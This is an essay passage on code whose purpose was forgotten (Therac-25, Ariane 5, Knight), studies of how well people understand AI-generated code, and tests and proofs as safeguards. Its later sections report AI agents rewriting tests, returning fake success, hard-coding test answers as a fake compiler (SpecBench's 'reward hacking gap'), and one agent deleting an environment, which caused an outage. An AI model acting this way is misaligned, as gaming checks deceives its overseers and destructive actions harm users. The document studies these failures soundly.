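The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six people massive overdoses, killing some of them. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, government documents and other sources. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so less is known about how the Canadian manufacturer, AECL, developed the software.

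On two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, the computer was a convenience added to hardware that could work without it. Both kept their hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent unsafe operation. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and left out some of the interlocks. The programmers started from the Therac-6 software and borrowed routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines.

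Two of the overdoses happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Each time, the operator entered X-ray treatment by mistake, moved the cursor back up the screen and changed the entry to electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and after the first part of that time the program stopped checking for corrections. If the operator finished the correction within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while other settings stayed at their X-ray values. Later simulations of the first Tyler accident gave doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical treatment.

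Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, then looked for the same fault in the centre's Therac-20. Ever since the centre acquired it, the machine had blown fuses whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that the students were triggering the same software error by editing the settings in unusual ways. Independent protective circuits kept the Therac-20's beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

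Before the accidents, AECL evidently did not know about the timing fault, a gap in its understanding of how the software worked. It also seems not to have known that the Therac-20's circuits were protecting patients from software errors. AECL's engineers must have known in general what interlocks were for, but the blown fuses looked like an electrical problem. The company's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors. When a clinic in Vancouver added its own interlock, AECL called it redundant.

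A skilled programmer might have found the timing fault by reading the code, though with difficulty, because the fault involved several tasks running at once. But the code alone could not have shown how dangerous the fault was, since the same error blew fuses on one machine and killed people on another. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and "not a quality of the software itself".

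### How far poor testing and deployment explain the failures

One can describe all three cases without mentioning the code's purpose. Knight's technician missed a server, Ariane's engineers skipped a test, and AECL had poor software practices.

This ordinary explanation fits Knight's case better. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the losses, and whoever did it would not have needed to know what Power Peg was for. Automatic limits on the firm's total position could also have stopped the trading early. The old code still made the mistake much more expensive. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the eighth server would probably only have failed to handle the new orders properly.

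The explanation is only partly convincing for Ariane. The board said that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault, but that nobody ran one mainly because the specification did not include the trajectory. The engineers had written the tests from the specification, so the assumption missing from the specification was also missing from the tests. Similarly, the clinic's agent wrote both code and tests from the same reading of a request.

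A different test might have caught the error even if nobody had thought about that assumption. The engineers had planned to simulate the complete flight with the real inertial reference systems. In 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because the simulator could not produce precise enough signals and partly because they considered the units already proven. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought it would have been better to test the real units with less precision.

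The decision to shut a unit down after an error was another ordinary mistake. The engineers had been thinking of random hardware faults, where it makes sense to switch to a backup. But both units had the same software, so a design error disabled both. An error in a function that the rocket needed could have caused the same loss.

Inadequate testing is a weaker explanation for the Therac-25 accidents. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Tyler fault until the hospital's physicist told them to type the correction quickly. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote afterwards that tests were unlikely to find every error that depends on such precise timing. The machines had run for thousands of hours without an accident. AECL's broader practices explain a good deal. The FDA complained of an apparent lack of software specifications and test plans, and the company was slow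 to follow up reports of injuries. Leveson and Turner warn against attributing an accident to a single cause, which is also a reason not to blame the Therac-25 accidents entirely on forgotten assumptions.

Good general precautions can therefore prevent a disaster even when nobody knows what a piece of code is for. Knowing its purpose can take much less effort, and it lets people remove or switch off code they no longer need. The Ariane board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless it is needed. To follow that rule, someone has to know what each function is for. The board also wanted engineers to give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code itself.

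A search for unused code, by a person or an agent, might well have found Power Peg, which Knight had not used for nine years. It would have missed Ariane's alignment function, which ran on every flight. An agent might suspect that aligning a moving rocket is pointless, but it would need to know about the countdown to be sure that nobody still needed the result.

These cases are weak evidence of how often obsolete code causes harm, because people investigate failures and mostly ignore code that is useless but harmless. The alignment function also ran after lift-off on Ariane 4 and never caused this failure there. The engineers' reluctance to change working software was reasonable, even though it turned out badly.

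### Changes made with agents in 2025 and 2026

The evidence from coding agents is thin. None of the incidents below clearly shows that an agent's change failed because neither the people nor the agent knew the purpose of the changed code.

The closest example is a small change to the Linux kernel, though it probably did no harm. Corbet (2025) reports in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that the developer Sasha Levin reviewed, tested and submitted a change written entirely by a language model, including its description. The change also removed `__read_mostly`, which marks data that seldom changes so that the kernel can store it apart from data that changes often.

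The maintainer who accepted the change, posting as nevets (2025) in *ReviewGPT*, missed that it removed the marker. Nevets had assumed that Levin wrote the code and would not have dropped the marker without mentioning it. On reflection, nevets thought the marker could probably go, because speed did not matter much for that data, but that it should have been removed in a separate change.

The maintainer had assumed that a trusted colleague had thought about the deletion. This assumption is normally a sensible way to save time, but it fails if an agent made the deletion and the colleague did not notice. Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that, in the debate that followed, one developer proposed that signing off a change should also mean that the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it.

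Two incidents at Amazon caused disruption. In 2025, engineers there asked an agent called Kiro to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud services. The agent's fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage, according to a Financial Times report that Neowin summarises in *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*. The outage mostly affected customers in parts of mainland China.

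Amazon blamed human error, saying in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) that misconfigured access controls can cause incidents with any developer tool. This is compatible with the report that its AI tools caused the outage, since the agent could have chosen a drastic repair and also had permissions it should not have had. Neither account establishes whether the agent lacked information about what the environment was for, or had that information and chose badly.

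The other incident affected Amazon's shopping site. An internal document for a March 2026 meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times as cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

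Like the Ariane specification, the wiki was a record that people relied on although it no longer matched the facts. An experienced colleague might have known that the page was out of date. According to Amazon, though, a person made the mistake after getting bad advice, so this is not a case of an agent changing code.

Surveys suggest that trouble with generated code is common but provide little evidence about its causes. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. In the previous six months, 81% had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools. They also reported that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before engineers fully understand it. Undo sells debugging tools, and the 81% is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for code written by people, which might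 well be close to 100% over six months at a large company.

A run of large outages in November 2026 is poor evidence about code written by agents. Microsoft's email service went down for most of a day, partly because of a faulty fix from July that had gone unnoticed for over three months. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it. The US Federal Aviation Administration traced its outage, which led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights, to a router problem.

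AI has made security flaws much faster to find, which may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the disruptions to companies patching on a much larger scale than before. Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, told Deutscher that companies deploy fixes "often without fully understanding how those changes will affect interconnected systems", which is more a lack of knowledge about how the software works than about what it is for.

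Clear cases are scarce, probably for two reasons. First, companies mostly investigate their own incidents and decide what to publish, whereas the Ariane board and the SEC investigated from outside and published detailed findings. Second, these failures can take years to appear. Power Peg caused its losses nine years after Knight stopped using it, and the reason for Ariane's alignment feature was more than ten years old. Most agent-written code is so new that the people who requested it can probably still say why. But agents also edit old code whose purpose people have already forgotten, and those edits could cause failures right away.

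## What experiments show about understanding generated code

Researchers can test what people know about a program within an hour of an agent writing it, without waiting the years it can take for forgotten code to cause a failure. Several groups have now done so in small experiments, mostly with students.

### Recognising and explaining one's own program

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Players place two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board and win by filling a row or column. The researchers randomly gave half the students a coding agent, which edited their files directly and showed them each change. The other half got a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.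 Both tools used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

The students had up to 50 minutes, and nobody told them that a test would follow. Agent users met more of the game's requirements and finished sooner. Everyone then answered 12 questions that another AI model had tailored to their own code. They could see only the snippets of code in the questions.

| What the questions asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
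| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is the purpose of this snippet? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Agent users averaged about 67% overall and chatbot users about 84%. The gaps are statistically significant for every type of question except the one about changes.

When asked which of two snippets came from their own code, agent users scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. But this tests memory, and a person can understand a program without remembering which of two equivalent forms it uses. Agent users also had more to remember, because their main files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the comparison group. The gap in explaining a snippet's purpose is more worrying, because the students could see the snippet and still could not say what it did for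 the game.

Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The questions can't have been very easy, because the chatbot users scored lower on them than on any other type. General knowledge may be a better explanation. One question asked what would happen to the page without the setting that centres it, and anyone who knows that setting could answer it for any page.

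The experiment compares an agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, so it does not show how agent users compare with people who work without AI. It also covers only one small game.

### Changing the code and finding its faults

In the second part of the experiment, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their own game, with help only from the chatbot. They had to let players win by taking the four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. The students who had used the agent earlier scored about 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

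The agent users had started with more complete games, though. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that this better starting code added about 18 points to their scores on the extension task, and that weaker comprehension took away about 20. Without the 18 points, the agent users would have been about 14 points behind. These estimates are less certain than the comprehension scores, because the researchers could not assign comprehension at random. More able students may be good at both understanding code and extending it, although the model adjusts for their scores on a background quiz. For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the unadjusted result may matter more, since the better starting code is part of what the agent provides.

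Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested understanding by planting faults in code. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The programs removed a line break from the end of a text, turned percentages into grades, and calculated invoices. The researchers then planted four faults, such as a plus swapped for a minus, in each program a participant had made and five in a ready-made version of the third.

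Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written, and their searches took 2 minutes 3 seconds on average. They found 80% in code they had generated, taking 2 minutes 33 seconds, and 67% in code they had never seen, taking 4 minutes 8 seconds. With their own code, they took 20% less time than with generated code and found 8.5 percentage points more of the faults.

Oertel and colleagues combined those two figures into the time per fault found, rather than testing each separately for significance, and adjusted for differences between the tasks and the participants. This gave 33 seconds for self-written code, 42 for generated code and 87 for unseen code. All the differences were significant, though the one between self-written and generated code was only just so (p = 0.043). People evidently learn a good deal about a program by prompting for it and checking the output, though less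 than by writing it.

Memory also accounts for part of this advantage. Participants said they spotted 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% of those they found in generated code. A person who returns to the code a year later may have lost much of that benefit.

Writing a program took nearly 25 minutes by hand and under 15 with the AI, while looking for faults took only about half a minute longer with the AI. Participants using the AI also missed about one more fault for every three programs. That may be acceptable for a grade calculator, but not for software that controls a radiation machine.

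### What people learn and remember

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 developers, more than half of whom had programmed for at least seven years. The developers had to learn Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to make a timer that prints every second while other code runs. Half of the developers could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write the complete code for both tasks.

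Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the library, reading code that uses it and finding errors. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, a significant difference. The AI group had not completed the earlier task significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. The researchers did this work at Anthropic, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest.

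This quiz tested whether people had learned a library, not whether they understood the programs they had just made. In the letters used earlier, it measured something closer to knowledge of the machine (M) than of the program (P). A weaker grasp of the library would probably make it harder to check the next program that uses it, but the experiment didn't test this.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such gaps last. It analysed 55 undergraduates who did three programming exercises in C, using either ChatGPT-4.5 or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the exercises and the web search users 69%. On ten open questions about the work, answered immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the web search users 53%. Forty-eight hours later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

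After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the other group. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had mostly failed to learn the material in the first place. This fits what Ginac calls non-construction, or accepting code without learning how it works.

The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the exercises, about 16 minutes compared with 24. This may be why they remembered less, and spending the extra time reading the generated code might have closed some of the gap. The participants were beginners doing coursework, and two days is short compared with the months that often pass before a programmer has to change something.

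### Small studies without a clear loss

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students worked first by themselves and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. They passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. On comprehension tests taken afterwards, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

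This is weak evidence that Copilot did no harm, because a sample of 15 could easily miss a real loss of ten percentage points. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew something about the application, which should have raised their scores and may have hidden a loss. Most of the questions were about existing code, whereas Balepur and colleagues asked about code the students had just added.

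Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) tested 21 people, and two later papers emphasise different parts of the result. Oertel and colleagues report that comprehension did not differ much between people with and without AI. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) stress that participants who let the AI steer them could complete the tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had done and applying it elsewhere. Both summaries can be accurate if some people understand much less when they use AI and others do not.

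### Ways of working with the tool

Other experiments also suggest that understanding depends a lot on how people use AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. Those who handed the whole job to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix errors averaged 24%, although they took the longest. People who generated code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. Each average covers only a handful of people.

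In Qiao and colleagues' study, students in the top half by comprehension score went back about 11 times per session to look at code they had just written or inserted, while the other students did so about twice. In the web game experiment, agent users who accepted changes one file at a time scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. Both groups scored below the chatbot users' average.

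In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Oertel and colleagues measured reliance on the model by how many lines of a participant's finished program came from it and how much of the task description the participant had copied into prompts. Participants who scored high on either measure took significantly longer per fault, and those who scored high on both did particularly badly.

The participants chose their own way of working, and those who knew more to begin with may have delegated less. The students who reviewed each file, for example, had also done better on the background quiz. The results therefore don't establish that developers can use AI safely if they stay engaged. To find out whether the habits themselves help, researchers would have to assign them to participants at random.

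### Old models and short tasks

Participants used much weaker models than those available in late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1, ChatGPT-4.5 and Qwen3-32B (the small model that Oertel and colleagues ran on their own hardware) date from early 2025. The researchers themselves used much better models. Oertel and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 for some of their study's programming, and Bergh and colleagues built their statistical analysis with Claude Fable 5.1.

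Better models could widen the gap in understanding, because people miss a chance to learn how to find faults when generated code works the first time. When Oertel and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B only the description of the grade calculator, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants who got that task therefore had to work out what was wrong, and several said that making mistakes had taught them where to look for faults.

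On the other hand, Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to follow. Newer models can probably also explain code better, but that helps only people who ask for an explanation, and people who merge an agent's work unread usually haven't asked.

The tasks were also much smaller than most real software. A developer who ignores 125 lines can go back and read them in a few minutes, but can't do that with 100,000 lines.

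### Reports from longer projects

Most of the evidence from longer projects is anecdotal. Storey taught a course in which student teams built products over a term, and encouraged the teams to use AI. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but Storey (2026) concluded that the bigger problem was that nobody could explain some design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

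That account is about rationale and mechanism. Four months later, in an interview for LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026), Storey said the students had also "lost track of what features they were trying to build and why", which is much closer to a loss of purpose. Both accounts are a teacher's recollections, and there was no comparison team. Student projects presumably failed in similar ways before AI, so it is hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

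The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) had a similar experience working alone. Willison had been asking AI for entire new features without reviewing the code. This worked surprisingly well, but Willison kept "getting lost in my own projects", without a firm idea of what they could do or how they worked. Each additional feature became harder to think about, until Willison could no longer decide with confidence where to take the projects next. Willison doesn't mention forgetting why the projects existed, but even a person who remembers a program's purpose will struggle to judge what it still needs if they don't know what it already does.

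There is one second-hand report of somebody forgetting what their software was for. Storey told LeadDev about a person with a working system who had "forgotten what it was he was even trying to create".

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other writings by practitioners from February 2025 to September 2026. A recurring theme is that lost understanding goes unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass, and becomes apparent when somebody has to change the program or deal with a failure. Developers describe being unable to explain code they have merged, and some say the reasons behind it have been lost too.

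The review shows what worries people who write about the subject, but not how common the problem is, so Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately give no frequencies. The sources are also not fully independent. Storey co-wrote the review, and publication peaked the month after Storey's post on cognitive debt. Willison was responding to the same post, and one of the 76 sources describes getting lost in nearly the same words as Willison. However, the reviewers excluded pieces that only restated Storey's position.

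Some longer-term figures come from Infobip, a communications company that has run an engineering internship since 2022. LeadDev reports that 96 former interns rated their own progress. Those who interned before AI use was widespread reported an average gain of 2.50 points in technical skill, and later groups reported 1.56. The ratings are retrospective and concern skill in general, not understanding of any particular system. They may also include what people learned after the internship, which would favor the earlier groups because they have had more time to improve.

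### Knowledge of purpose remains untested

Almost all the experimental questions tested memory of the code or knowledge of how it works. Even the questions labelled as being about purpose asked only what code does within the program. When Balepur and colleagues asked for the purpose of a function, the correct answer was that it keeps the on-screen board consistent with the stored game state. Qiao and colleagues' question on the "system objective", worth 2 of the 15 points, asked what functionality the functions in a certain file support. Someone could answer both correctly without knowing why anyone wanted the game or the application.

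The experiments could hardly have measured more than that. Participants received the requirements in writing and worked for an hour or two, so they had little chance to forget what the code was supposed to do. Oertel and colleagues displayed the task description next to the code while people looked for faults. Nobody needed the web game outside the experiment, so nothing in the world could make one of its rules obsolete, the way larger packs made a rule obsolete at the pharmacy.

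A similar question about the clinic's reminder program might be what the line containing `"confirmed"` does, and the correct answer would be that it selects the appointments with that status. The manager might get this wrong despite knowing exactly what the reminders are for, and a contractor could get it right without knowing that patients who move their appointments need a text too. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that people have lost track of the program's purpose.

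Delegation could leave people with more attention for the software's purpose. One student who favoured Copilot said it let them "use my knowledge of the larger picture to get things done", though the same student scored zero on the questions about what would happen if someone removed a piece of the code. But people who delegate have fewer occasions to ask what the customer wants, because the agent decides whatever the request left open. The existing experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

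### How researchers could test it

A proper test would follow teams for perhaps a year while they build something that other people need, such as booking software for clinics. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals, because teammates share what they know. Some teams could merge agents' code without reading it, while others would need a person to read and explain every change first. A third group that writes all its code by hand would be useful, but probably few professionals would agree to join it.

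The answers would be harder to obtain than the questions. Balepur and colleagues could generate both from the students' code, but code alone doesn't establish what a feature is for. Observers would have to attend the teams' conversations with the clinics and record each feature's purpose, what it assumes about patients and staff, and why the clinic chose it over the alternatives. They would not share these notes with the teams or ask any questions, since asking a clinic why it wants something could teach the team the answer.

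Every three months, the researchers would question each team member separately, without access to the code, documents or AI. A good question would describe a change in the world and ask what it means for the program. For example, if a clinic stops booking appointments and sees patients in the order they arrive, which features should the team remove, and which would still be useful? The researchers would also ask how the program works, to learn whether that knowledge fades along with knowledge of the program's purpose. In another round, team members could consult the records and an agent, to test how much of the purpose they can recover.

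A team's average score would not show how many features its members understand between them. If five people all know the purpose of the same 60% of features, nobody knows the purpose of the rest, but if each person knows a different 60%, together they might cover every feature. The researchers would therefore count the features that no one can explain and those that only one person can. They could also ask each member whom they would consult about a feature, and check whether that person knows. Storey suggests that teams ask similar questions, including when they last checked that each feature serves a user's need. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using individual scores to judge performance, because people would then have a reason to hide what they don't know.

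The study would need about 30 teams in each of its two groups to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large, relative to the variation between teams, as the one Shen and Tamkin found. With five people per team, that means 300 people for a year. A smaller first study could choose features of different ages from existing systems and ask both the people who requested them and the people who now maintain them what they are for. Without random assignment, it could not prove that agents cause teams to lose this knowledge, but it would show how quickly the knowledge is lost in teams that read their code and in teams that don't.

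## Whether specifications, tests and proofs can replace reading

Most of the experiments suggest that people know less about code that an agent wrote for them, but perhaps they don't need to know it. On this view, people should understand the specification and leave the code to machines. Programmers have done something similar for decades, since hardly any read the machine instructions that a compiler makes from their source code.

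### The comparison with compilers

Several developers at an engineering conference in late 2025 told an employee of the security company Trail of Bits that coding agents are the next step after compilers. They said some programmers had once resisted the programming language C because it gave them less control than assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) rejects the comparison because compilers come with a guarantee that agents lack.

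The guarantee depends on the source language having a defined meaning. Java's specification runs to 892 pages, and programmers can rely on it, as *Nondeterminism's not the problem* points out. A compiler that doesn't preserve the meaning of the source code has a fault that somebody can fix. But according to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*, when a program misbehaves, the programmer's misunderstanding of the language is a much more likely cause than a compiler fault. The programmer can find that mistake in the source code without looking at the machine instructions.

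A request in ordinary language has no precisely defined meaning. "Text every patient a reminder the day before" doesn't settle what happens to a patient who has moved an appointment. An agent that leaves those patients out hasn't mistranslated the request, because the request didn't specify how to handle them.

Even exact input, such as source code, can leave the intended behaviour unclear. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three gave the obvious translation, and none mentioned that the two versions can behave differently. Adding one to the largest possible integer has no defined result in C, while in Python it gives a larger integer. This difference rarely matters, but if other code relied on what one particular C compiler did in that case, the models had no way to determine which behaviour to keep.

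Compilers also normally give the same output for the same input, and agents often don't. Trail of Bits considers this the essential difference. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, says it is why nobody can certify an agent the way engineers certified older code generators. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* disputes this, arguing that a compiler would be just as useful if it chose at random where to store each value, and that a language model would be no more trustworthy with its randomness switched off.

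Repeatable results let people test a tool once and rely on it afterwards. But a perfectly repeatable agent would still have to guess about moved appointments, so the prompt's lack of a fixed meaning seems the bigger obstacle. A prompt could have a fixed meaning if it settled every case, but writing it would then more or less be programming.

### Tests and StrongDM's scenarios

Tests can't detect a fault in a case that nobody thought to try.

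A team at StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to computer systems, relies entirely on such checks. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules forbid people to write or review code. The team began with three people in July 2025 and soon found that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents took shortcuts such as `return true`, which makes code report success whatever happens. They could also rewrite a test to match faulty code.

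The team therefore uses scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't see them. An AI model judges the results. The team estimates "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. If 970 of 1,000 runs would, satisfaction is 97%. That number doesn't show whether the 30 failures were scattered or all affected the same kind of user.

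The scenarios run against imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Drive, so the team can run thousands an hour without disturbing the real services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that agents built these "digital twins" from the services' public documentation. The team also checked them against popular programs that connect to the real services. A twin can still repeat a mistake in the documentation, and every scenario that depends on it will then give a misleading result.

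Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology both writes and judges the code. Human testers are useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer. If the AI models that write and test the code share a wrong assumption, even thousands of test scenarios may miss the resulting fault, just as the clinic's tests missed moved appointments.

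This objection is weaker where people choose the scenarios, and StrongDM says its people define the scenarios and constraints. A receptionist, for example, could add a scenario in which a patient moves an appointment. The AI judge might still assess the result incorrectly, but it would at least be evaluating the right case.

McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so it is hard to tell how well the method works. It is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, or $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate.

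Tests are more independent when someone who understood the program wrote them before the agent changed anything. Trail of Bits describes a user for whom Vendetect, a tool that detects copied code, had crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function, which can crash a Python program by calling itself too many times, and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. Claude's explanation had seemed plausible even to the developer who had written the function months earlier.

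The old tests failed, which showed that the rewrite had broken something. Finding the right repair still took some knowledge of the program and several minutes of work. The developer knew that the function would never call itself more than a few times on real input, and eventually traced the crash to two files whose names differed only in capitalisation.

One possible compromise is to read only the tests. In *I still care about the code*, a developer wants to keep up with at least the test code. At the clinic, someone who read the list of tests might notice that it included a cancelled appointment but not a moved one.

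### Automated review

An automated reviewer reads the code instead of a person. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request, check their findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review averages about 20 minutes and typically costs $15 to $25. After the company began using the tool on nearly every pull request, the share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

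Anthropic's engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This rate counts false alarms and doesn't measure how many bugs the tool misses. A reviewer could report 100 bugs, be right about 99, and overlook 500 others. The rate also understates false alarms if engineers ignore some incorrect findings instead of marking them.

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached production. The company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a substantial improvement. For the same reason, these bugs were probably harder to find than most, and the reviewer may well catch more than a third of bugs in general. But about two-thirds of the bugs behind these incidents would have got past both the existing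 checks and the reviewer.

Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, guesses that code that fails in production often looks fine in the change itself. If so, part of the problem lies outside the code. For example, the clinic's line about confirmed appointments looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the booking program records a rescheduled appointment.

Anthropic's tool does not approve changes, and the company says approval is "still a human call". According to Osmani, the person who approves a change now also has to decide how carefully to read it. They need to know enough about the system to recognise its sensitive parts, even if they don't read most of the code.

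### Written specifications and SpecBench

In spec-driven development, people write or approve a specification before an agent starts coding, and change it when they want something different. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit organise the work this way. StrongDM went further and released its own coding agent, Attractor, as three documents with no code. Anyone who wants the program gives the documents to an agent and asks it to write the code.

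This leaves people with a description they can discuss without knowing a programming language, but the description doesn't show whether the agent followed it. A computer can't check code against ordinary prose the way it can run a test. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls the specifications in such tools "informal and uncheckable".

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents follow a specification when the tests they can see cover only part of it. The 30 tasks ranged from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Agents received a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined features.

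For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a program that followed it should pass both the visible and hidden tests. The researchers subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible pass rate and called the difference the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

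The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues focused on the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded, and found that it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size (their summary rounds this to 28). On that trend, a gap of 15 points at 5,000 lines would become 42 points at 50,000.

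Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks were difficult, and some large ones were easy to divide. Still, the largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. One likely reason is that larger programs have many more possible interactions between features. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950, and developers don't usually test every pair.

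The most striking failure was a C compiler that could not compile anything new. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each test and printed the stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The automatic search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

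Such tricks were rare. More often, the agents built each feature separately, and the features failed when a hidden test combined them. The term "reward hacking" is therefore a little misleading for most of the gap, which includes ordinary failures to build a working system. Either way, the visible tests pass and the user gets a program that doesn't work.

Giving agents more visible tests had mixed results. Tests that combined features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points, so its numbers are rough. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the study used models from early 2026 or earlier, so newer models would probably do better on the same tasks. However, people are also likely to give newer models larger tasks.

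The problem also occurred under close human supervision. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude had built under continuous human guidance. It had passed all of the more than 900 test programs in a respected collection that its developers used. It also handled over 97% of the valid programs in SpecBench's hidden tests that combined features. But it accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. Nobody had noticed because the original collection checked only that correct programs ran correctly.

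### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof can cover every input, including combinations that nobody thought to test. Somebody writes the specification in a formal language, a person or an agent writes a proof that the code meets it, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the checker can be small, so people can trust it without trusting whoever wrote the proof. In the earlier notation, the proof shows that P and M together give S.

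Verified software has been rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). Agents have made writing proofs much faster. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The proof took 102 days, including the development of the method, and runs to about 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor that the proof relied on.

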